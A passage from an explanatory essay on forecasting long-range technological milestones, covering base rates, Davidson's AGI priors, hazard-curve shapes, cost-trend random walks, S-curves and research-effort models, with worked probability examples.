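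He estimated a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. Except for flying to the Moon, which was on the same list, these would have produced much lower numbers. Forecasters call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's analogy with one that favours its own view. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises this problem with loose comparisons between AI and fast-breeding fruit flies. Using several classes doesn't settle such disputes, but it makes it harder to win them by choosing one convenient comparison. Choosing the classes before working out what each implies also helps.

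#### What counts as a trial

So far, a trial has been a year of work, but a year in which a field doubles in size probably offers more chances than a year in which it doesn't grow. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions. The first counts each 4% increase in the number of researchers as one trial, because research fields typically grow by about 4% a year. AI had been growing by about 11% a year, which makes nearly three trials a year. The second counts each 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems as one trial, because he assumed that 1% more researchers help about as much as 5% more computation.

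His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researchers and 15% with computation. The higher figures depend on forecasts of how fast research effort will grow, and those forecasts become very uncertain after a few decades.

#### The results

Davidson combined the versions by giving each a starting weight, which he chose by intuition. In his central case, he gave 30% to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then shifted weight away from the versions that gave the highest probabilities of AGI by 2020.

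| | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High-end | 18% | 35% |

The central probability rises much less than it would under simple compounding. From the start of 2021, the two deadlines are sixteen and eighty years away, and an 8% chance in each of five sixteen-year blocks would compound to 34%. Davidson's 20% is lower because each failed year reduces the annual chance, he assigns some probability to "never", and he assumed the inputs to AI research would grow more slowly after 2036.

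These 2021 figures are out of date, and even in 2021 they were not Davidson's overall view of when AGI would arrive. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how many researchers and how much computation the field was using, and that AGI didn't yet exist. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems had become and how fast they were improving, though he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. Anyone forecasting AGI today has to add that evidence, including developments since 2021. The method is more useful for milestones with little direct evidence of progress, or as a starting point before looking at that evidence.

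### The seventy-year example again

If the seventy-year project had a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead of Laplace's 1/2, its chance of success next year would be 1/370. Its chance would be 50/419, or 12%, within fifty years and 200/569, or 35%, within two hundred years. The table applies the same formula to other starting points. The last column shows the time by which the chance of success reaches 50%.

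| First-trial probability | Within 50 more years | Within 200 more years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 41% | 74% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 30% | 63% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 23% | 54% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 12% | 35% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 4% | 16% | 1,069 years |
| 1/3000 | 2% | 6% | 3,069 years |

All six forecasters have seen the same seventy years of failure. They disagree only because they began with different views of how hard the task was, and the failures have partly narrowed the gap. Davidson found the same thing for AGI. The lack of success by 2020 was a reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but it could not justify going below about 5%. To reach 1%, a forecaster had to believe from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or rely on evidence outside the model, such as the limits of existing systems.

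Allowing a 10% chance that the machine is impossible also lowers this forecast much less than it lowered the one from Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure are unsurprising even if the machine is possible, so the probability that it is impossible rises only from 10% to 12%. The two-hundred-year forecast falls from 35% to 31%.

### How long past goals took

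The best data on waiting times come from mathematics, where it is usually clear when a problem was posed and when it was solved. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which follows both solved and open conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Leaving out the open ones would make the typical wait look too short. Bergal included them by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics that counts each unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least as long as it has been open.

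The share of famous conjectures still unsolved closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. That corresponds to a constant annual chance of about 1/170 that a conjecture is solved, or 26% within fifty years and 69% within two hundred. By the IPCC's definitions, the average famous conjecture is unlikely to be solved within fifty years but likely to be within two hundred.

Any base rate could go out of date when methods change, and this one may already have. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI systems have been solving problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, including three that OpenAI announced together in August. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told the magazine that the models are "dramatically" changing how mathematicians do research. If that continues, a rate estimated from centuries of unaided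 human work will be too low for the next fifty years.

For technologies the data are much messier, because it is often unclear when the clock should start or stop. Leonardo described an idea related to the contact lens in 1508, a German ophthalmologist fitted the first glass lenses in 1888, and lenses that people could wear for most of the day arrived in 1949. The wait was between 61 and 441 years, depending on which attempt counts as the first. For speech recognition, the end point is unclear. A machine could recognise sixteen words in 1962 and another about a thousand in 1976, and commercial products followed in the 1990s, but many people would say that it only started to work well with the phone assistants of the 2010s. A forecaster can make the wait look like fourteen years or fifty by changing the definition of success, as with the three fusion milestones.

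Another delay comes after the invention. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced energy technologies from invention to widespread commercial use and found that this took from 20 to almost 70 years. This suggests that fusion would supply a large share of the world's electricity only decades after the first working plant, if it ever did. The range doesn't help forecast when a company will first sell fusion electricity.

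### The failures that nobody lists

Gross and colleagues' study includes only technologies that eventually succeeded, a flaw shared by most collections of this kind. People remember the goals someone reached and forget most of the others, so a list of well-known achievements makes success look more common than it was. It can also distort the waiting times, because it leaves out projects that are still going after a century.

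Nuclear weapons are a rare case where the failures are fairly well documented. By one count, 34 countries have tried to acquire them and nine, about a quarter, have succeeded. The successful programmes took fourteen years on average, while the unsuccessful ones ran for about twenty. Someone who looked only at the successes would wrongly conclude that a country that wants a bomb should expect one in about fourteen years. Some of the countries counted as failures could have built a bomb but chose not to.

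Davidson ran into this problem with his most important reference class. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, he lists achievements such as the theory of the fundamental particles, the spread of the steam engine and the discovery of antibiotics, which took 78 years on average. Taken at face value, that average suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. But he had picked the examples because they succeeded, so he divided his cautious estimate of 1/100 by three, to get 1/300. He had no data to support the factor of three, which lowers the two-hundred-year forecast in the seventy-year example from 54% to 35%. That is a large change to base on a guess, but making no correction would probably be a larger error.

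The list has another problem that correcting for forgotten failures doesn't fix. When the first commercial steam engine appeared in 1712, nobody was trying to supply 80% of America's power with steam by 1860. Davidson chose that end point afterwards, whereas a forecaster has to name the milestone in advance. Davidson accepted that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration, which was one of his reasons for caution.

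The same bias affects a much larger set of cases. Brian Potter, whose results (Roughly) Daily quotes, used the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of 166 inventions could have appeared. He found that 64% arrived within fifty years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within fifty years of the date by which the invention had become straightforward. If the annual chance were constant, it would be about 2% in the first case and nearly 5% in the second, roughly six and fourteen times Davidson's 1/300. These rates shouldn't be applied to a technology that doesn't exist yet, because all 166 inventions happened and Potter counted only the years after the necessary parts were in place. The results do suggest that long delays often occur because a necessary part is missing, such as the aeroplane's engine. In such cases, the annual chance may be close to zero for a long time and then rise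 quickly.

The conjectures are also subject to selection bias, but its direction is hard to tell. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make the waits look too short. But a problem may also become famous because it went unsolved for so long, which would make the waits look too long.

### "Always thirty years away"

Forecasters can keep giving the same distance to a milestone without making a mistake, despite the old joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. If the annual chance of success is constant at about 2.3%, the median date is thirty years away. After a year without success, it is still thirty years away, because the chance for each coming year hasn't changed. A forecaster could therefore have said "thirty years" in 1960, 1990 and 2020 without contradicting herself.

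Her estimate would still have to be plausible given what has happened. At 2.3% a year, the probability of seventy straight years of failure is about 20%, which is low but hardly refutes the estimate. If she had given a 90% chance of success within thirty years, sixty years of failure would have had a probability of only 1%, and repeating the forecast unchanged would mean ignoring strong evidence against it.

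A constant annual chance of 2.3% would also mean a 69% chance within fifty years and a 99% chance within two hundred, which few people who make the joke believe.

A forecaster doesn't know the annual chance of reaching the milestone, and a long run of failures should lower her estimate of it. Under Laplace's rule, the median further wait after n failed years is n + 1 years, so it is 31 years after thirty years of failure and 71 after seventy. The average wait is no use here because it is infinite under this rule. The annual probability might be tiny, and the wait would then be enormous. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait also grows by a year each year, but from 299 years at the start to 369 after seventy. The proportional increase is smaller because seventy years of failure are much less surprising to someone who never expected quick success.

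So far, the forecaster has learned each year only that the milestone hasn't happened. In practice, a project can fail to reach its goal and still get closer to it. If everyone agrees that a machine needs six components and engineers finish one every ten years, the expected time remaining should shrink. A forecast that stayed at thirty years would need an explanation, such as engineers repeatedly discovering that they need another component. A contributor to *Which way should we update about uncertain events, over time?*, a discussion prompted by the risk of nuclear war, points out that the correct response to a run of failures depends on the forecaster's model.

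A year in which nobody tried should hardly count as a failure. Davidson's trials are years of sustained effort, so if a field shuts down for thirty years, the count of failures stops and we learn little from the gap. Landing people on Titan is an extreme case because nobody has made a serious attempt. We would learn very little about how hard it is from seventy years without one.

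## Drawing the curve from fifty to two hundred years

Suppose a forecaster weighs past cases and failures and estimates a 10% chance that a milestone will happen within fifty years. Her estimate for two hundred years could reasonably be 19%, 34% or 81%, depending on how she thinks the annual chance will change.

S(t) is the probability that the milestone still hasn't happened after t years, so the cumulative probability is 1 − S(t). Every curve starts from the same invented figure, S(50) = 90%. If each annual chance is small, S(t) is almost exactly e^(−H), where H is the sum of the annual chances over the first t years. A 10% chance within fifty years corresponds to an H of about 0.105, and the curves differ only in how much the next 150 years add to it.

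### The same chance every year

If the annual chance stays at about 0.21%, the annual chances add up to 0.42 over two hundred years, four times the fifty-year total. That corresponds to a 34% probability of reaching the milestone, the same result as the compounding rule gives.

A constant annual chance suits a steady search, in which people try candidates at about the same rate and learn nothing about the next attempt from a failed one. Famous mathematical conjectures come close to this pattern as a group, though any single conjecture may have followed a quite different one.

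The forecaster can test whether she believes the chance is constant by imagining that fifty years have passed without success. If she would still give 10% for the next fifty years, she believes it is constant. Many people would change the figure, and whether they would raise or lower it determines the shape of their curve.

### A rate that nobody knows

Forecasters rarely know the annual chance of reaching a milestone. A forecaster might believe that the chance is constant but have little idea whether it is 1% or 0.01%. To get a forecast, she has to average the probabilities implied by all the rates she considers possible, and the resulting curve has a different shape from the curve for any single rate.

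To see why, suppose she thinks the milestone is equally likely to be easy, with a 19% chance in every fifty-year block, or hard, with a 1% chance. Her forecast for the first block is the average, 10%. If fifty years pass without success, she should lean towards "hard", because the chance of no success was 99% for a hard milestone and only 81% for an easy one. The probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 55%, and her forecast for the next block falls to 9.1%. After two hundred years without success, she would be 69% sure that it is hard, and her forecast for the next fifty years would be only 6.6%.

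In both possibilities, the true annual chance of reaching the milestone stays constant. Her estimate of it falls because she would expect a long period without success if the true rate were low.

Her current forecast for two hundred years already takes this into account. It is 30%, the average of 57% for an easy milestone and 4% for a hard one.

Instead of two possibilities, she could allow a whole range of rates. A common choice is the exponential distribution, in which rates near zero are the most probable and higher ones become steadily less so. Write λ for the unknown rate, and suppose that it averages 1/450 a year. If she knew λ, the probability of no success after t years would be e^(−λt). Averaging that over the distribution gives

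S(t) = ∫ 450e^(−450λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = 450/(450 + t)

where the integral runs over every λ from zero upwards. This makes S(50) equal to 450/500, or 90%, as required, and S(200) equal to 450/650, or 69%. The cumulative probability by two hundred years is therefore 31%. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule is the same curve with 450 replaced by the number of years already spent without success.

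With an uncertain rate, the two-hundred-year result of 31% is only a little below the 34% for a known rate, but the gap grows with the horizon. By a thousand years, the figures are 69% and 88%. The gap also grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. In the most extreme case, she gives a 10% chance that the milestone is bound to happen within fifty years and a 90% chance that it is impossible, so her probability stays at 10% at every later date. If she starts from 10% at fifty years, uncertainty about a constant rate can't raise the two-hundred-year figure above 34%, and to go higher, she needs a reason to think the rate will rise.

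### A milestone that may be impossible

Omar gave his milestone a 20% chance of ever happening, so the probability of no success within t years is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5^(t/50). His forecast therefore rose only from 10% at fifty years to 19% at two hundred.

Omar's annual chance falls for the same reason as before, but much faster, because one of the possibilities he considers has a rate of zero. His annual chance starts at about 0.28%, higher than the constant rate of 0.21%. It falls to 0.15% after fifty years without success and to 0.02% after two hundred. By then he would give a 1.5% chance that the milestone will ever happen.

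### A missing prerequisite

In all the curves so far, the annual chance stays level or falls. It can also rise, most obviously when a milestone depends on another advance, as powered flight depended on a light enough engine.

In the simplest rising curve, the annual chance starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, so that it is twice as high in year 100 as in year 50. On a graph, the annual chances then form a triangle, and their total is its area. Making the base four times as long also makes the triangle four times as tall, so its area is sixteen times as large. The total therefore rises from 0.105 after fifty years to 1.69 after two hundred. As a formula,

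S(t) = 0.9^((t/50)²)

and S(200) is 0.9^16, or 19%. The cumulative probability is 81%, although this forecaster agreed with all the others about the first fifty years.

The 81% figure depends on the strong assumption that the annual chance keeps rising for two centuries, to about 1.7%. A more cautious model assumes that the milestone has a single missing prerequisite. The prerequisite has a small, constant chance of arriving each year, and once it exists, the milestone has the same annual chance. Each step needs a rate of about 1.06% a year for the two together to give 10% within fifty years. The probability that the milestone has not arrived after t years is then (1 + λt)e^(−λt), with λ = 0.0106, which gives a 63% chance that it arrives within two hundred years. Its annual chance rises quickly at first, because the prerequisite becomes steadily more likely to be in place, but never exceeds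 1.06%.

Meeting a prerequisite can also raise the annual chance in one jump. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers engineered pandemics, whose annual risk might jump once enough people have the knowledge and tools to design a virus. To see whether forecasters expected this, he converted their cumulative probabilities to annual ones. In a tournament on existential risk, the median expert gave a 1.22% chance by 2030 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median was 8% for 2050 and 10.25% for 2100. Those figures imply an annual chance of about 0.36% between 2030 and 2050 but only 0.05% between 2050 and 2100.

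If the earlier rate had continued to 2100, the cumulative probability would have been 23%, more than twice what the experts gave. The medians may not match any single expert's curve, but a lower rate later on is plausible, since better science might first create such a danger and later help to control it. An annual chance that rises for a few decades won't necessarily keep rising for two centuries.

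### Choosing between the curves

All five curves in the table use invented inputs and give a 10% probability of success within fifty years. The "second fifty years" column shows the chance of success in years 51 to 100 if the first fifty years have passed without success.

| Assumption | S(t) | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Second fifty years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% eventual probability | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5^(t/50) | 15% | 19% | 6% | never |
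| Unknown constant rate | 450/(450 + t) | 18% | 31% | 9% | 450 years |
| Known constant rate | 0.9^(t/50) | 19% | 34% | 10% | 329 years |
| One missing prerequisite | (1 + λt)e^(−λt) | 29% | 63% | 21% | 158 years |
| Annual chance grows with time | 0.9^((t/50)²) | 34% | 81% | 27% | 128 years |

For at least the first fifty years, the forecaster couldn't find out which curve is right just by waiting. Each curve gives a 90% chance of no success by then, so fifty years without success would fit all five equally well. She would have to look instead at why the milestone hasn't happened.

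A forecaster can reasonably draw a curve in which the annual chance rises if she can name what is missing and point to progress on it. Landing people on Titan would need a spacecraft that could keep a crew alive for years, and she can check whether anyone is building one. The case for a rising curve is weaker if people have had all the obvious parts for decades and still failed. There is then probably an obstacle nobody has identified, and she should expect the annual chance to fall as failures accumulate. If experts disagree about whether the laws of physics allow the milestone, or whether anyone would ever pay for it, she also needs to cap the probability that it ever happens.

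These reasons can apply together, since someone who can name the missing parts may still doubt that anyone can make them. If the eventual probability is 60% and the annual chance would otherwise grow in proportion to time, a forecast of 10% by fifty years rises to 57% by two hundred, compared with 81% without that 60% limit. A forecaster who can't choose between the curves can average them. Weighting the five rows equally gives 46%, though that average is no better justified than the weights.

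### Milestones on a measured trend

If a milestone is a threshold on something people already measure, such as the cost of a solar panel, the forecaster can work out the curve's shape starting from how far the cost still has to fall and how fast it has been falling, rather than choose a shape by judgment.

The best-known method comes from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. They used the natural logarithm of cost because it falls in a straight line when cost falls by the same percentage every year.

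Farmer and Lafond model a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year's log cost equals the previous year's, plus a constant average change (the drift), plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's fall starts from the higher level. In a model that fits a straight line through the data, the cost would be expected to return to the line. For solar modules, they estimated a drift of −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 0.15.

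Forecasts from this model go wrong in two ways. Shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has only estimated the drift from a limited number of years. If K is the size of a typical shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used, the expected squared error is close to

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the drift. An error of one percentage point in the drift repeats every year, so after a hundred years the forecast is off by a hundred points. Because the second term contains the square of the horizon, it overtakes the first once the horizon is longer than the historical record.

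With 33 years of data on solar modules, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction for a forecast twenty years ahead. The factor grows to about 5 at fifty years and about 280 at two hundred, where nearly all the error comes from uncertainty in the drift and the forecast hardly constrains the cost.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*. They picked a past date, made a forecast from only the five yearly changes before it, and compared the forecast with what happened. Doing this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind, so Farmer and Lafond widened their forecasts to account for this.

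The tests covered horizons of at most twenty years, a tenth of the two-hundred-year span, and at the longer horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond looked at each full record before deciding whether its cost was falling, and the thirteen technologies they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to leave out.

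Still, the solar forecast has held up so far. A drift of −0.10 from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt implies about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical 2023 module cost of $0.26, in 2020 dollars.

### A threshold worked through

Suppose a machine becomes worth buying once its cost falls to about a twentieth of today's, a drop of 3 in the natural logarithm. In this invented example, the log cost falls by 0.05 a year on average, with yearly shocks of 0.15. Without shocks, it would reach the threshold in sixty years.

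The shocks spread the possible dates on both sides of sixty. The *first-passage formula* gives the probability that a random walk with drift has touched a threshold at least once by year T:

Φ((μT − a)/(σ√T)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μT + a)/(σ√T))

Here a is the distance to the threshold, μ is the average yearly fall and σ is the size of the shocks. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The first term is the probability that the cost is below the threshold in year T. The second adds the probability that the cost fell below the threshold earlier but has since risen back above it, which counts because the milestone is reached the first time the cost falls below the threshold.

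For fifty years, the first term is 32% and the second is 7%, so the probability is about 39%. It rises to 94% for a hundred years and over 99% for two hundred. The formula treats cost as changing continuously, and checking the price only once a year would lower the fifty-year figure by a few points.

The 39% for fifty years reflects real uncertainty about the outcome, even if the model is right. The central estimate is sixty years, so the cost would have to fall faster than average to reach the threshold in fifty. At two hundred years almost none of that uncertainty remains, because the log cost would have fallen by 10 on average, more than three times the distance required, and no plausible run of bad shocks could cancel that out. The model gives over 99% because it assumes that the average fall is 0.05 a year and will stay there until the cost reaches the threshold. If the forecaster is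 70% sure of that assumption, her probability for two hundred years is about 70%.

The next table compares three views of the same machine.

| What the forecaster believes about the trend | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average fall is exactly 0.05 a year and will last | 39% | 94% | over 99% |
| It will last, but she has estimated it from thirty years of data | 43% | 77% | 90% |
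| The average is exactly 0.05, but there is a 30% chance that the cost levels off for good above the threshold | 27% | 66% | 70% |

With only thirty years of data, the true average fall could well be 0.02 or 0.08. This uncertainty slightly raises the fifty-year probability, because a faster fall could bring the crossing within fifty years. It lowers the probabilities for later dates, because a fall close to zero might never lead to a crossing. The possibility of levelling off reduces every figure by the same proportion, as doubt about the eventual probability always does.

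The trend has to last only about sixty years, not two hundred, for the cost to fall far enough. If the threshold were much closer to today's cost, the forecast would require much less confidence in the distant future. A forecaster should work out how long the trend must continue before considering whether it can last for centuries.

### When trends bend

Wind power shows how a trend can continue for decades and still never reach a threshold. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of electricity into its components and found that solar modules and the rest of a solar installation have both become cheaper by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become cheaper by about 4% a year, but the rest of a wind farm's construction cost hasn't fallen, probably because bigger turbines are harder to install.

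As turbines get cheaper, the costs that don't fall make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the average cost of onshore wind power to reach $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. If their turbine trend continued after 2050, the cost would fall below $40 in the early 2060s but never reach $30. Someone who fitted a single exponential curve to the total cost would forecast that it would eventually fall below every threshold, however low. The $35 floor is also an extrapolation, based on about three decades of roughly flat installation costs, and someone could find a cheaper way to install turbines in the next two centuries.

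For solar, they forecast a cost of about $8 in 2050 if the exponential fall continues. But they also point out that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If costs fall because manufacturers gain experience, slower growth means costs fall more slowly, and the 2050 estimate rises to between $12 and $15.

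In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared how technologies' costs fell before and after growth went from accelerating to steady. Annual cost declines were faster after the change in only six of 19 records, but the *learning rate*, the percentage fall in cost each time total production doubles, rose in ten of 17. The two results are compatible because production takes longer to double as a technology matures. All but two of the 19 records came from single countries or regions, and annual cost declines sped up in the two global ones.

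Progress can also speed up. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (*Energy Policy*, 2015) reported that costs began to fall faster with experience in five of eight energy technologies, including compact fluorescent lamps and installed solar power. The study attributes part of the change to government programmes that promoted them. Forecasters could not have predicted those programmes from the earlier cost data.

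In recent decades, people who expected the solar trend to fade have done badly. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, checked the cost assumptions of 40 studies of solar, wind and batteries against actual costs and found them too high. According to pv magazine, which covers the solar industry, some projections for large solar plants in 2050 were 30% above the prices buyers were already paying. This is a good reason not to assume a strong trend is about to end, but it is weak evidence about the next two hundred years, especially since solar is a famous case because its cost fell so far.

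### Thresholds on adoption

Many milestones concern how widely people use a technology, such as fusion supplying a tenth of the world's electricity. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The forecaster therefore has to estimate both how fast adoption will grow and where it will level off. If it levels off below the milestone's threshold, a longer horizon doesn't make the milestone more likely.

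*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested S-curve forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, even when made decades ahead from only the data up to 5% of the final level. But every technology in the collection had already gone through its S-curve, so the test couldn't measure how often a technology stalls after reaching its first 5%.

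The final level is especially hard to estimate. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis (2026), found that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate it, and that the error can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. The thesis estimated with 90% confidence that solar power would produce between 13 and 470 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, and the later paper narrowed this range to between 18 and 290. The paper's median of about 85 is similar to all the useful energy people consume today. Solar power would very likely reach ten petawatt-hours a year by 2050 on either range, while reaching 100 would be slightly less likely than not.

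Other researchers doubt that a single fitted curve is the best tool. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) argues that after their first peak, wind and solar power grow steadily for a long period, with bursts and slowdowns. In its hindcasts, measures based on these phases performed better than both fitted S-curves and simple year-on-year trends. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, accepts S-curves as useful summaries of past adoption but warns that careless use can make a politically contested process look inevitable.

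Forecasters can't use any of these methods for fusion yet. The S-curve tests began once a technology had reached 5% of its final level, and fusion supplies no electricity. To estimate the probability that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2226, they have to forecast the first sale from one of the five curves and then estimate how fast adoption might follow.

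## Allowing for interruption and acceleration

All of these curves measure time in years, but some years contain far more progress than others. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units* (2020), the world economy took 2,900 years to grow about tenfold between 3700 BC and 800 BC, but only 52 years to do so between 1966 and 2018. If the recent rate continued, the economy would be 10,000 times its 2018 size by 2226. Hanson thinks growth has to slow eventually, because the speed of light and the number of atoms within reach limit it. To extend a fifty-year forecast to two hundred years, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how much research those years will contain.

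### Counting effort instead of years

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way to do this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the total amount of work that will solve it. People can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well. For an economical fusion reactor, they may not know even the order of magnitude. In such cases he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a difficulty between 10 and 100 units of work is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

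log(z/x) / log(y/x)

In an invented example, one unit is the amount of research done this year. Before the project began, the forecaster thought its difficulty lay between 5 and 50,000 units and gave each of the four tenfold ranges a probability of 25%. Researchers have since spent 50 units without success, which rules out the lowest range and raises the probability of each of the other three to one third. From here, every doubling of the total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of success.

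If effort stays at today's level, the total doubles to 100 units in fifty years, and the chance of success is 10%. Over two hundred years the total reaches 250 units, about two and a third doublings, and the chance is 23%. The last fifty of those years increase the total by only a quarter.

Growing effort changes this a lot. The table keeps the same belief about difficulty and varies only the amount of research.

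| Research effort from now on | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year | 8% | 15% |
| Stays flat | 10% | 23% |
| Grows by 2% a year for fifty years, then stays flat | 14% | 35% |
| Grows by 2% a year throughout | 14% | 58% |

In the bottom row, each fifty-year block adds 14 or 15 percentage points to the probability, but by the end the field is doing more than fifty times as much research a year as it does today. In the top row, the field will only ever do another 100 units of research, so the probability never rises above 16%, even though the forecaster is certain that the problem has a solution.

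Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution of difficulties, which has no upper limit. The chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is then α/z, where z is the effort spent so far and α is a constant. In a field that has long grown at a steady rate g, each year's effort is about g times the total, so the annual chance stays at about α × g. If difficulties follow this distribution, the compounding rule suits a field that keeps growing steadily, but in a field of fixed size the annual chance falls over time.

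The famous mathematical conjectures may be an example. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their numbers grew exponentially. If so, the annual chance of 1/170 depended on a growing supply of mathematicians, and a forecaster who extends it to 2226 assumes that this supply, or some substitute for it, will keep growing.

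Whole fields seem to behave in a similar way. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt notes that the count of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line, while spending has grown exponentially. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. The rule is approximate, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to fit worst at the beginning and end of a field, when problems at some levels of difficulty are scarce.

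The even spread is also a poor choice when the forecaster knows something about the difficulty. Landing people on Titan includes a large, fairly predictable job of building and flying a spacecraft, so no lucky idea could reduce the total effort below what that job requires. Another problem might have a slow method that is sure to work, so the probability would jump once people had put in enough effort to complete it. The formula also assumes that some amount of effort will succeed, so a forecaster who doubts this still has to multiply the result by the probability of eventual success.

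### Whether effort can keep growing

Research effort has grown quickly for decades without speeding up progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of American productivity with the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. The growth produced per researcher has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, and most of that drop reflects the extra researchers.

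Research could remain as productive as ever in some fields even if its productivity fell across the whole economy, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies. By the time of their study, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields became about 5% less productive each year, and the productivity of research on cancer and heart disease fell at a similar rate.

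The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research effort must double every thirteen years to keep growth constant. Over two centuries, that means more than fifteen doublings, or over 30,000 times today's effort, which is far more than human researchers could supply.

Slower growth is still growth, however. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this argument about the economy, and it matters even more for a single milestone, which needs only a finite amount of progress. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives an equation that makes it possible to work out how long that progress might take:

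growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here N is the number of people and A is the stock of knowledge, measured by how productive it makes them. The exponent λ measures the benefit of having more people, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The constant α sets the starting pace. Jones uses a β of about 3 when λ is 1, based on results from Bloom and colleagues.

Suppose a milestone will become affordable once productivity is twice today's level. If productivity kept growing at 1% a year, doubling would take about 70 years. With a constant population and a β of 3, the equation gives about 233 years. If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year, productivity rises by 30% in the first fifty years and by another 23 percentage points in the next 150. It levels off at 59% above today's level, so the milestone never happens. Jones's alternative settings raise that ceiling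 to about 90%, still short of double.

The United Nations (2024) projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, still used a peak of 10.3 billion, in 2084. On these projections, there will be more people in 2076 than there are today.

The population forecasts for later dates differ widely. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov) projects 2.3–2.9 billion people in 2200 if women have about 1.5 children each, and 33–37 billion if they have about 2.5. *Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extends the United Nations' statistical method to 2300. *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) reports the median of that forecast as 7.5 billion and the range as 2–26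 billion.

The lower figures deserve serious weight. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it hasn't recovered. Two-thirds of people already live in countries where the birth rate is too low to sustain the population without immigration.

A shrinking population could still increase its research for some time by training a larger share of its members as researchers. This has a limit, because some people must do other essential work, such as growing food. A forecaster can mostly ignore population when the deadline is 2076, but with a deadline of 2226, population might determine whether a slow and expensive project ever finishes.

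### Halts and delays

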